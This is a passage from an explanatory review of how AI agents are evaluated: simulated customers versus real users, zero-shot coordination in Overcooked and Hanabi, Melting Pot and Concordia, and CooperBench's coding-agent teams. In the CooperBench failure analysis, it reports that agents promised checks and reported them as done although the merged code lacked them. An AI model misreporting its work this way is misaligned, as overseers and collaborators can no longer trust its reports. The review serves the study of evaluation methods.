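| 100 minus calibration error | 91.9 | 88.1 | 3.8 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23.1 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **16.7** |

Style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap, and it includes habits that may hardly affect an agent, such as how often the customer uses dashes. The best simulators came near the human level on calibration error, the part closest to a benchmark's score. GPT-4o had an error of 9.6 points, while two groups of people differed by 8.1. A similar comparison between people would make the 15.1 points in *Lost in Simulation* easier to interpret, although the two studies defined task difficulty differently.

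Other differences between simulated users and people are more likely to make the agent's work easier. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave details only when asked and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o playing the same customer needed three. People also used more accusing language. Asking GPT-5 mini to hold back information, vary its tone and show frustration brought some habits closer to people's but exaggerated others, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

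The simulators were also poor substitutes for human judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but it rated task success slightly lower.

The database check did not match people's opinions either. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues take this as a weakness of the check, which is partly right because a single pass or fail can't distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal. But customers can't see the database, so some may have approved work that was wrong.

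### Whether simulation flatters agents

The second study found that the agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues call an "easy mode". On the same 165 tasks, it succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The figure for people comes from 495 conversations, so its margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points either way, and the larger gaps are too big to be due to chance.

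*Lost in Simulation* gives weaker support for a general bias of this kind. On the 18 selected tasks, the agent's success rate was about 5 points higher with the simulated customer than with US participants, but changing the simulator's prompt moved the simulated rate between 46.7% and 55.6%. Simulation also underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and it overestimated success for one group of speakers but not the other.

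Both studies found that simulated customers are much more polite than people and that success rates measured with them can be off by several points. Differences in design could explain why only one found a broad upward bias. The studies used different agents, and Seshadri and colleagues compared people with a single simulator on shop tasks only, while the other study used 31 simulators and two kinds of business. In the larger study, four simulators trained specifically to imitate users gave lower success rates than people did. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism, so a simulator can make an agent look worse by playing its role badly.

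People can play their role badly too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Many people had misunderstood the instructions or followed only some of them. Real customers have no such instructions to misread, so part of the lower success rate with people may come from the role-play. But real customers are also vague and change their minds, and a careful simulator removes that difficulty.

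### Testing the tests

These studies also raise the question of whether a simulator that scores well on a measure of resemblance is actually good. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by damaging a simulator on purpose. They took real sessions in which users and agents made things such as web apps and games, and replayed them once with a normal simulator and once with a faulty one. A test suite counted as catching a fault if at least one of its measures gave the faulty simulator a reliably lower score.

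They chose ten faults, which fall into three groups:

- **Faults that distort comparisons between agents.** The simulator favours one agent, or turns the real user's annoyance with the original agent into a permanent trait.
- **Faults that change how users behave as a group.** It approves broken work, stops too early, or reveals all its requirements at the start.
- **Faults that misrepresent the particular user.** It pursues a different goal, drops requirements, changes its writing style, switches language, or helps to debug the code.

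The measures from two earlier projects, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, detected six faults each. Those from VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users, detected five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. None of the four detected a simulator that favoured one agent, although this can directly change a ranking. When the simulator approved broken work, VISTA's best measure for telling whole groups of sessions apart ranked the faulty group above the normal one almost every time.

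The User-Sim Index may do better than zero in customer service, the setting its designers built it for. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues applied it to much longer creative and technical projects.

The new suite that they propose works on three levels:

1. **Ranking.** A language model labels each user reaction, and agents gain points for acceptance and lose them for corrections and rejections. The suite then compares the resulting order of agents with one based on real users' reactions.
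2. **Behaviour of the group.** It compares simulated users as a whole with real ones: what they do, how much they write, how they respond to errors, and how much of the information comes from them.
3. **Individual sessions.** It checks whether each replay keeps the original user's goal, requirements and personality.

This suite detected all ten faults, but the researchers designed it after seeing what the earlier ones had missed. A fairer test would use faults they had not considered. Detecting a fault from the average over many sessions is also easier than identifying a single bad session. The suite's best measure for individual sessions ranked a normal replay above one that misrepresented its user only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold strict enough to let through just 5% of the faulty replays, it kept only 10% of the normal ones.

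The researchers then compared six simulators on 351 sessions with real users. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the total is the geometric mean of the scores for the three levels.

| Simulator | Ranking | Group behaviour | Individual sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' design with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | **87** | 83 | **70** |
| SimulatorArena | **57** | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Researchers' design with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | **84** | 64 |
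| Researchers' design with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led on all three levels. SimulatorArena's was the best at ranking nine agents, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67. If there were no ties, it put 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. The simulator based on Sonnet 5 had the highest total, but its correlation was only 0.44, or about 10 pairs in the wrong order. Resembling users more closely did not lead to a better ranking here.

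A simulated user can miss a difference between agents. In one replay, the request was for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

All eight authors list Arena among their affiliations. Arena runs evaluations with real users, so it has a commercial interest in doubts about simulators. The researchers also designed three of the six simulators, one of which came first on a suite they designed. They used the same language model to label reactions in the simulated sessions and in the real sessions used for the reference ranking. If the model tends to mislabel certain reactions, the two rankings could look more similar than they are.

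### Why simulators are still useful

The first reason to simulate users is that it costs less than recruiting people. In 2025, one run of all 279 τ²-bench tasks with GPT-4.1 as both agent and user cost about $40. Participants in *Lost in Simulation* were expected to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, one run of the 115 shop tasks would take people a total of 17 to 19 hours, and developers would need new participants for every version of the agent.

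Simulated sessions are also easier to repeat than sessions with people, although the conversations still vary from run to run. A developer can test two versions of an agent with the same simulated customers on the same day, and a third version a month later if the model that simulates them is still available.

A simulator doesn't need to give the right success rate if only the order of the agents matters. If it adds 10 points to every agent's score, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the simulator helps some agents more than others. For example, a simulator that gives all its requirements at the start removes the advantage of an agent that is good at asking for them.

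There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Lost in Simulation* and the User-Sim Index study each had people work with only one agent, so neither can show whether simulators rank agents correctly. Kim and colleagues compared SWE-WhatIf's ranking of five coding models with Agent Arena's, which came from real users' sessions. The two rankings ordered nine of the ten pairs of models the same way, and SWE-Together's published ranking matched Agent Arena's on eight. A one-pair difference is too small to show that either simulator is better, but both results suggest that simulators can get a rough order right. The order of closely ranked agents is less reliable. In SWE-INTERACT, the top two agents swapped places when a different model simulated the user.

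### What each use requires

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. That set should cover every domain and include easy and hard tasks. How much more testing is needed depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Use of the simulator | What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in an agent | The agent caused the failures | Read a sample of failed conversations and count critical simulator errors |
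| Ranking agents | The simulator's errors affect all agents alike | Have people rank some of the agents, including closely matched ones, and repeat the simulation with other user models |
| Estimating success with real users | Success rates match at each level of difficulty | Have people do a sample of the same tasks, and compare the calibration error with the difference between two groups of people |
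| Making claims about a particular group | The simulator represents that group | Recruit people from the group and report their results separately |
| Predicting users' ratings | The simulator judges the agent as people do | Compare its survey answers with those of people who used the same agent |
| Training an agent | Skills learned with the simulator also work with people | Test the trained agent with people whose conversations did not shape the simulator |

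Simulated users need the least validation for finding faults, because a developer can read the conversation and see whether the agent made a mistake. A simulator that misses some problems can still help find others. Claims about real users' success or satisfaction require the most validation, because a plausible conversation doesn't show how many people would have had a similar one.

A simulator that passes a check with one agent may be inaccurate with another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that five simulators ranked in largely the same order as before. But they compared the simulators with people who had talked to GPT-5.2, and those people might have behaved differently with Gemini, for example by losing patience sooner if it asked more questions.

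## Testing agents with partners they have not met

A simulated customer is one kind of unfamiliar partner. Researchers who train agents for cooperative games study the problem more directly, by pairing agents that have never played together to measure zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a new partner without practice. Most of their agents are small networks that can play only one game, so the scores are weak evidence about current language models. But anyone who tests an agent with a partner has to choose the partner, and results from these games vary greatly with that choice.

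### Private conventions

Developers often train and test agents in self-play, which pairs an agent with a copy of itself. Self-play led to superhuman results in competitive games such as chess and Go. In a cooperative game, a self-play score can be a misleading guide to how an agent will do with other partners, because two copies share every habit they learned in training. Suppose agent A hints about red cards to tell its partner to play its newest card, while agent B uses the same hint to tell its partner to discard that card. Each agent plays perfectly with its own copy, but when A gives the hint to B, B discards the card it should play.

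Cross-play reveals this by pairing an agent with one that trained separately. Suppose each agent scores 10 with its copy and 2 with the other agent:

| | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 10 | 2 |
| **Agent B** | 2 | 10 |

average self-play score = (10 + 10) / 2 = 10

average cross-play score = (2 + 2) / 2 = 2

The gap is 8 points. Averaging all four cells would give 6, a score that no pair achieved. The gap is calculated the same way for larger groups. With ten agents, the table has 10 self-play cells on the diagonal and 90 cross-play cells.

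### Overcooked and Hanabi

Researchers use two games most often. In the research version of Overcooked, two cooks move around a small kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, fetch a plate and deliver the soup. Both can see the whole kitchen, and both receive the same reward. In some kitchens they mainly have to avoid blocking each other, while in others they have to pass each other ingredients.

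A person can play one of the cooks in a web browser. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested agents from a public demonstration this way in the simplest kitchen. When the human player left plates on several counters, the agents often stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

In the card game Hanabi, a team of two to five players builds five stacks of cards in order. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints, for example to point out all of a partner's red cards. The maximum score is 25, and in the version most researchers use, a team that makes three mistakes gets 0. Because players can communicate only through these moves, good teams agree that a hint means more than its literal content. Even agents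 with hand-written rules depend on such agreements. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes one called SmartBot, which works out what other players know by assuming that they all follow the same rules it does. If a partner plays differently, SmartBot can conclude that one of its own cards can't be any card in the game.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to train agents without private conventions. The method relabels interchangeable features, such as Hanabi's colours, during training, so that an agent can't give red a special meaning. People who played with the resulting agent scored 15.75 on average. An earlier hand-written agent had averaged around 15 with different people, so the improvement was modest.

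Cross-play scores also depend on which unfamiliar partners an agent is tested with. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had Hanabi agents play with copies of themselves, with separately trained agents of the same type, and with a pool of other types. One agent, trained by off-belief learning, averaged 24.2 with copies and 23.9 with agents of its own type, but only 13.5 with the mixed pool. The pool included an agent that moved at random, with which no agent could score well, so the 13.5 partly reflects the partners. Still, a test limited to agents of the same type would have missed most of the drop in score.

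A small gap between self-play and cross-play isn't necessarily a good sign either, because an agent that does badly with everyone can also have a small gap. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* gives an example from Forced Coordination, a kitchen in Overcooked. Agents trained with an older method scored 38 with copies of themselves and 43 with strangers, a gap of 5. Agents trained with the paper's new method scored 193 and 160, a gap of 33, but they did almost four times as well with strangers as the older method's agents.

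### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar situations

Cross-play can fail even when the agents have nothing to agree on. Gessler and colleagues show this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which turns on a numbered light bulb. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal, so he can always be right without knowing Alice's habits. But agents trained in self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got every answer right with every partner.

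To find out how much of the problem in Overcooked has this cause, they trained ten agents in the usual way and ten with more varied starting positions. To get these positions, they repeatedly had the agents in the second group play with each other and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then practised from the saved situations with a copy of itself. The agents didn't learn from the games they played with each other, so they couldn't develop shared conventions.

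| Kitchen | Usual training: with copies | With strangers | Varied starts: with copies | With strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, agents did much better with new partners after practising from varied starting points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

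Gessler and colleagues describe the gap between agents' scores with their own copies and with strangers as nearly closed. This is true of Forced Coordination but not of Coordination Ring, where 71 of the original 118 points remain. However, the gap in Coordination Ring understates the agents' progress with strangers, because their scores with copies also rose. They scored 198 with strangers, close to what the first group scored with copies. Gessler and colleagues suspect that this kitchen has two equally good strategies, so the remaining gap may come from a real need for partners to agree on one.

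The agents practised in situations that their later test partners had helped create. This is a fair way to find the cause of the failures, but it doesn't show that the agents would cope with partners from outside the group.

*OvercookedV2* is a version of the game in which agents have to communicate. Each cook sees only the area nearby, and the required recipe changes. In many kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe. In one kitchen, that cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 with unfamiliar partners; scores can be negative because the game deducts points for wrong dishes. Varied starts raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17, and Other-Play raised it to 4. Fictitious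 Co-Play, which trains an agent with many self-play agents and earlier versions of them, did best with unfamiliar partners, scoring 46, but its agent scored only 64 with a copy of itself.

The hardest new kitchens have no such button. The cooks find out only whether a delivery was correct, so strangers have to work out a code as they play. In these kitchens, no method averaged more than 23 points with strangers, while self-play agents averaged 145 and 194 with copies of themselves.

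Researchers still use the original game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, from 2026, tested agents in five of its kitchens, including with 40 people. Using the game seems reasonable for testing robustness, because an agent that freezes when someone leaves a plate in an unusual place is a poor partner even if the failure has nothing to do with conventions. But good results in this game are weak evidence that an agent can reach an understanding with a stranger.

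The same paper includes a better test of this, in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and have to reach four different goals. They can divide the goals among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with unfamiliar partners. The new method scored 957 with unfamiliar partners, and no other method tested exceeded 237.

### Building a varied set of partners

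Cross-play is too easy a test if separately trained agents all behave alike. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead creates test partners with different preferences.

**Generation.** Each partner receives the normal game reward plus a bonus or penalty for certain events:

partner's reward = *r* + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + …

*r* is the game's reward, each *φ* records whether an event has just happened, such as picking up a plate, and each weight *w* sets how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. Random weights produce many different partners. Keeping *r* in the formula discourages partners from sabotaging the game. A second agent trains alongside each partner, receives only *r*, and learns the best response, meaning the most successful way to play with that partner.

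**Selection.** Partners can behave differently and still require the same response. For example, one cook may always fetch plates from the left and another from the right, but in both cases the best response may be to cook the onions. Wang and colleagues therefore select partners whose best responses differ. They count the events in each best response, calculate how similar every pair of these counts is, and look for the group with the largest determinant of the resulting similarity matrix. For two responses whose counts are scaled to length 1 and have similarity *s*, the determinant is

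1 × 1 − *s* × *s* = 1 − *s*².

It is 0 if the responses are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The final set also includes earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners.

Evaluators divide the agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with the same partner. For example, if an agent scores 60 with a weak partner and 100 with a strong one, and the best responses score 80 and 200, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.50. The agent's raw score is higher with the strong partner, but it is a smaller share of the best response's score. The overall result is the average of the middle half of the ratios. The best response is also trained, so its score may fall short of the true maximum, which would make the agent look too good.

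Wang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of five training methods with rankings from human players. A value of 1 means the same order:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The comparison covers only two kitchens, and plain self-play ranked last with every set of partners, so only the order of the other four methods could differ. Even so, the bottom row shows that testing with self-play partners can mislead. In Counter Circuit, it swapped the methods that ranked first and fourth with human players.

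Wang and colleagues also found that agents reached a smaller share of the possible score with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Training with a larger group of partners helped less with experts, perhaps because the training groups contained too few kinds of expert.

The partners are only as varied as the list of events the designer writes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a list can't cover everything that matters in real use. A person who hesitates, gets distracted or changes strategy halfway through may not fit any fixed set of likes and dislikes.

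### Human proxies for Hanabi

Researchers can also test agents with human proxies, which imitate recorded human play. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four proxies for Hanabi from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live.

They first trained a clone, a network that predicts the move a human player would make. Clones tend to fail in situations that the records don't cover. In three-player games among themselves, the clones scored 0 about 71% of the time. The researchers then let the networks improve through self-play while penalising them for moving away from human habits:

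training loss = (1 − *λ*) × game loss + *λ* × distance from the clone

The game loss falls as the agent plays better. The distance compares the two networks' probabilities for each move, and *λ* sets how much human habits count. The resulting proxies scored 0 in only about 0.3% of three-player games.

To check that the proxies still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues had them predict moves in human games they had not seen. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the human's move 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points below the clones. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and knew a similar amount about a card when they played it.

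The researchers released 3,079 of the games for other teams to use in training. They keep the proxies on a server, so that nobody can tune an agent to them. A team registers its experiment in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games. The first two-player results included these:

| Agent | Trained on the released games? | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 | 22 |
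| Best response to a clone | Yes | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 19 |
| Plain self-play | No | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a guide to the conventions | No | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without the guide | No | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone | Yes | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning, which trains an agent to rely on what the game reveals instead of on conventions, came first without using any human games. The clone predicted human moves better than the other tested agents but came last, so predicting what a person will do is not enough to make an agent a good partner.

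DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games. It did better with three players, averaging 14.62 with the guide, the highest score among the agents limited to the released data. The researchers had no three-player version of off-belief learning to compare it with. Newer models have long since replaced R1, so these scores don't show the limit of what language models can do.

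The proxies represent a particular kind of player, because everyone in the data followed the H-group conventions, a detailed set of strategies popular on the site. Scores in the released two-player games average 23.4 out of 25. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players combine these strategies in different ways, so the data still contain a range of styles. But first-time Hanabi players would use few of these strategies.

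When the researchers trained the best response on a clone of the complete data, its score with the proxies rose from 19.41 to 22.59, almost the 22.76 that the proxies themselves scored. An agent can therefore do well on this test by learning how these particular players play, which is partly why the researchers restrict the data. They had not yet tested the proxies in games with people, which would be the most direct check.

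### High scores and unpopular partners

Testing an agent with a proxy that plays exactly like a person still doesn't show whether people would want to play with the agent again. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared SmartBot, a rule-based agent, with an agent trained by Other-Play. Each participant played with both agents without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about teamwork. According to MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, people found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked playing with it even when the team scored well.

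People liked Other-Play, the learned agent, less than SmartBot, but it copes better with other unfamiliar agents. In the 2025 study, Other-Play averaged 16.4 with the mixed pool, while SmartBot averaged 10.4. A test that used only other agents as partners would therefore have favoured Other-Play.

The 2025 study repeated the comparison with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and rated each as a teammate. The team's score still predicted the ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.20 excluding the agent that moved at random, even though participants earned more money for higher scores. Average scores with the mixed pool of agents had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.05).

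People now gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar ratings, whereas earlier they had clearly preferred SmartBot. Agents trained by off-belief learning were among the highest rated, which shows that people don't object to learned agents as such. Off-belief learning also had the best two-player results with human proxies, so two quite different tests support it.

Siu and colleagues also looked for other features of an agent that predict its ratings. The variety of its actions (0.30) and how closely its actions were linked to its partner's (0.33) predicted ratings slightly better than the score did. But each agent has only one value for each feature, so without the random agent, the comparison uses only seven agents, which also differ in many other ways. This is not enough to establish which feature people care about, though it can help researchers choose what to study next.

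A simpler test gives a better idea of what annoys people. Participants could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses that came after the agent played a card, 43% followed a card it should have known was unplayable. Agents rarely make such mistakes when they play with each other, so averages from those games would hardly reflect them.

People in another game cared whether the AI left them room to act. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), players collected targets with an AI, and one participant praised an agent for moving out of the way when both were heading for the same target.

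### Groups with partly conflicting interests

In Overcooked and Hanabi, everyone gets the same reward, but partners in other settings often have partly different goals. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) provides more than 250 test scenarios, most involving mixed interests, to measure how a trained group behaves among unfamiliar agents. The trained agents know the physical environment but have never met the other agents, called the background population. In resident scenarios, the trained agents are the majority. In visitor scenarios, they join a larger group that already has its own habits.

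In one visitor scenario, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve that plant green ones. Players get 2 points for eating a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster the more common their colour is, so everyone gains when one colour dominates. The four visitors are too few to make red the main crop, so they do best by accepting green. In a second scenario, the same kind of visitors join a group that plants red, so they can help plant it.

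The main score is the average reward of the trained agents, excluding the background population. It can be used to compare groups, but agents that gain reward at the background population's expense can also score well. Agapiou and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the background population's average reward, which would show whether the trained agents harmed the group they joined.

To compare scenarios with different point scales, results are converted so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually one that trained directly on the test scenario. The converted scores are sometimes misleading. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent had the best score.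 The background agents were competent cooks, and the random agent helped most by staying out of their way, while the trained agents interfered.

The background agents are also programs. Some were trained in the usual way and selected for a habit, such as planting green berries, and others follow simple rules, such as cleaning only when others clean. These behaviours are recognisable, but the suite includes no evidence of how common each is among the people or agents a deployed system would meet.

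### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that applied the same approach to language-model agents. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. The scenarios take place entirely in text. In one type, workers decide whether to strike for higher pay or keep working and earn a wage in the meantime. In another, friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one, although a pub may turn out to be closed.

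All agents used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the software around it, such as its memory and the way it presented the situation to the model. This kept teams with more money from winning by using a better model. The results therefore show what this software could get out of a weak model from 2024, and are weak evidence about the social skills of current models.

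Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners. Because raw scores from different scenarios aren't comparable, the organisers ranked the agents with Elo, the rating system from chess. The best agents then played with each other in a final round of cross-play, so a finalist's result depended partly on who else had qualified. The paper gives the number of finalists as five in one place and six in another.

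Elo ratings can be unstable when agents are closely matched, so Smith and colleagues also tried three methods based on voting. One of them, Copeland's method, counts how many rivals each agent beats in direct comparisons. All the methods put the same three agents at the top. This agreement makes their lead more convincing than Elo alone would, but it doesn't show that they would also lead with different partners or scenarios.

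The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. This is hard to interpret, because an agent with a stubborn partner may be unable to reach the maximum. Dividing by the score of a best response, as in ZSC-Eval, would help to distinguish low scores caused by weak agents from those caused by impossible situations. The comparison with a simple baseline, which the organisers call the rational agent, is more informative, and only five agents did significantly better than this baseline.

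Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. There were only 14 scenarios, and they differ in many ways, so this gap doesn't prove that a lack of these skills caused the lower scores.

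Several participants reported that their agents did much better on the public scenarios than on the new ones. Smith and colleagues take this as a possible sign that teams fitted their agents to the situations they could practise on. If so, scores from the public scenarios alone would have overestimated how well the agents cooperate with strangers.

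## Measuring coordination in teams of language-model agents

The agents in the Concordia contest had partly conflicting interests. Developers also split one job among several agents that share a goal. To find out what the split costs, evaluators compare the team's score with the solo baseline, the score of one agent doing all of the same work:

coordination gap = solo baseline − joint score.

### A CooperBench task

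Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, gave pairs of agents programming work that overlaps. One task concerns a program's serialization code, which turns data into a form that a computer can store. One agent has to make images modifiable there, and the other has to add a backup function to the same code. The test works as follows:

1. Each agent gets a copy of the program on its own virtual computer and a description of its own feature. It can't see its partner's description or files.
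2. Both agents work at the same time, for up to 100 actions each. Either can send a message at any point, and the other receives it before its next step.
3. A program merges the two sets of changes. A small language model resolves trivial conflicts, such as different indentation. If any other conflict remains, both agents fail.
4. The merged code has to pass the tests for both features.

Only the merged result counts, so the agents may also divide the two features differently.

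The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Khatua and colleagues wrote groups of 2 to 12 features for the same version of a library, and every pair within a group is a task. For each group they also wrote one solution that implements all the features and passes all the tests, so every task can be solved. But in 77.3% of tasks the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other run a high risk of failing.

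In the January version of the paper, pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features. This coordination gap is about 25 percentage points, or 50% of the solo score, which is the figure the paper gives. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The version for the COLM conference in October reports that pairs succeeded on about 30% of tasks.

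The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues defined difficulty by how often agents fail alone, so part of this pattern follows from the definition. If no agent can solve a task alone, working in pairs cannot lower the success rate.

For the October version, Khatua and colleagues tested pairs of human developers under the same constraints, including being unable to see each other's code. The pairs solved about nine in ten tasks, so people can work well under these conditions. Because no solo score can exceed 100%, splitting the work lowered the developers' score by at most about 10 points.

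### What the messages achieved

Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks without messages. Allowing messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly change any model's success rate. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication.

According to the paper, the reason is that agents mostly used messages to agree on who would edit which lines. Two agents can agree on this and still write incompatible code. In one case, they settled the line ranges but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

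Agents whose first message contained a plan had merge conflicts in 29.4% of sessions, compared with 51.5% for the others. Agents also mentioned specific line numbers more often in sessions without conflicts (32.6 times on average, compared with 22.5 in sessions with conflicts). Planning may not be the cause of the lower conflict rate, because better agents may both plan more and make fewer mistakes. Instructing a random half of the pairs to begin with a plan would test whether planning itself prevents conflicts. Khatua and colleagues tried to improve the agents' instructions in general, but this helped only marginally.

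They then read 50 failed sessions to find out why the agents had failed:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent learns of its partner's plan but works as if the partner's code will not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check at certain lines and reports it as done, but the merged code doesn't contain it |
| Failed communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

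Fluent messages can hide coordination failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes one agent warning its partner that adding a certain section would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. This sounds cooperative, but it avoids a conflict only if the first agent leaves the section out. The two agents ended up with incompatible designs.

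Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, because models learn to be wary of claims they can't check, and an agent can't check anything its partner reports. They have not tested this idea. They suggest that agents paste the exact definition of a function into a message, so that the partner has something definite to build on.

### What the coordination gap contains

A team can score lower than its members even when they never get in each other's way. If each of two agents completes its own feature 70% of the time, and their successes are independent, both features work in only

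0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

of tasks. Anyone who compared this with the 70% for single features would blame coordination for a loss of 21 points that has nothing to do with it.

CooperBench avoids this mistake because its solo agent also has to complete both features. If the solo agent's two successes were independent too, it would score 49% and the gap would be zero. But they are probably linked, since an agent that misreads the program is likely to get both features wrong. In the extreme case, the solo agent would get both right 70% of the time and neither right 30%, and the gap would be 21 points even if the partners didn't interfere with each other. However, the solo agent also has twice as much to do and remember in one session, which may lower its score and make the gap look too small.

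The October version addresses this by looking only at pairs where each agent can solve its own feature alone. Even the best models failed on about half of these. This is better evidence of a coordination problem than the overall gap, but an agent that has solved a feature once won't always solve it again. If agents repeat their success 85% of the time, both will succeed in 0.85² ≈ 72% of new attempts, and the other 28% will fail even if the agents don't interfere with each other. The repeat rate would have to be as low as about 71% to explain all of the failures. That seems low for features the agents can solve, so poor coordination probably accounts for a good part of the failures.

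A cleaner method is to test the same code twice, before and after merging. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) does this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 pairs of tasks that it classes as contradictory. When two agents worked in parallel with the reference tests, each agent's changes passed their own tests 98% of the time. If the agents' successes were independent, both would pass about 96% of the time (0.98²), but the merged code passed only 38% of the time. In another condition with the reference tests, the merged code passed 98% of the time, so compatible solutions existed. The loss would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

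In a small experiment on 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brings an extra feature, some decline is expected even if coordination gets no harder. By the same arithmetic as before, the two-agent rate corresponds to about 83% per agent, which would give 57% for three agents and 47% for four. Actual success was 10 and 17 points lower, so adding agents seems to have made coordination harder too, although the tasks came from only three groups of features.

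### Partners and who goes first

CooperBench's main results come from pairs of agents that use the same model. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models alone, with copies of themselves and with different models. The task was to solve a maze. Each partner saw only part of the map, so the two had to share what they knew and agree on a route.

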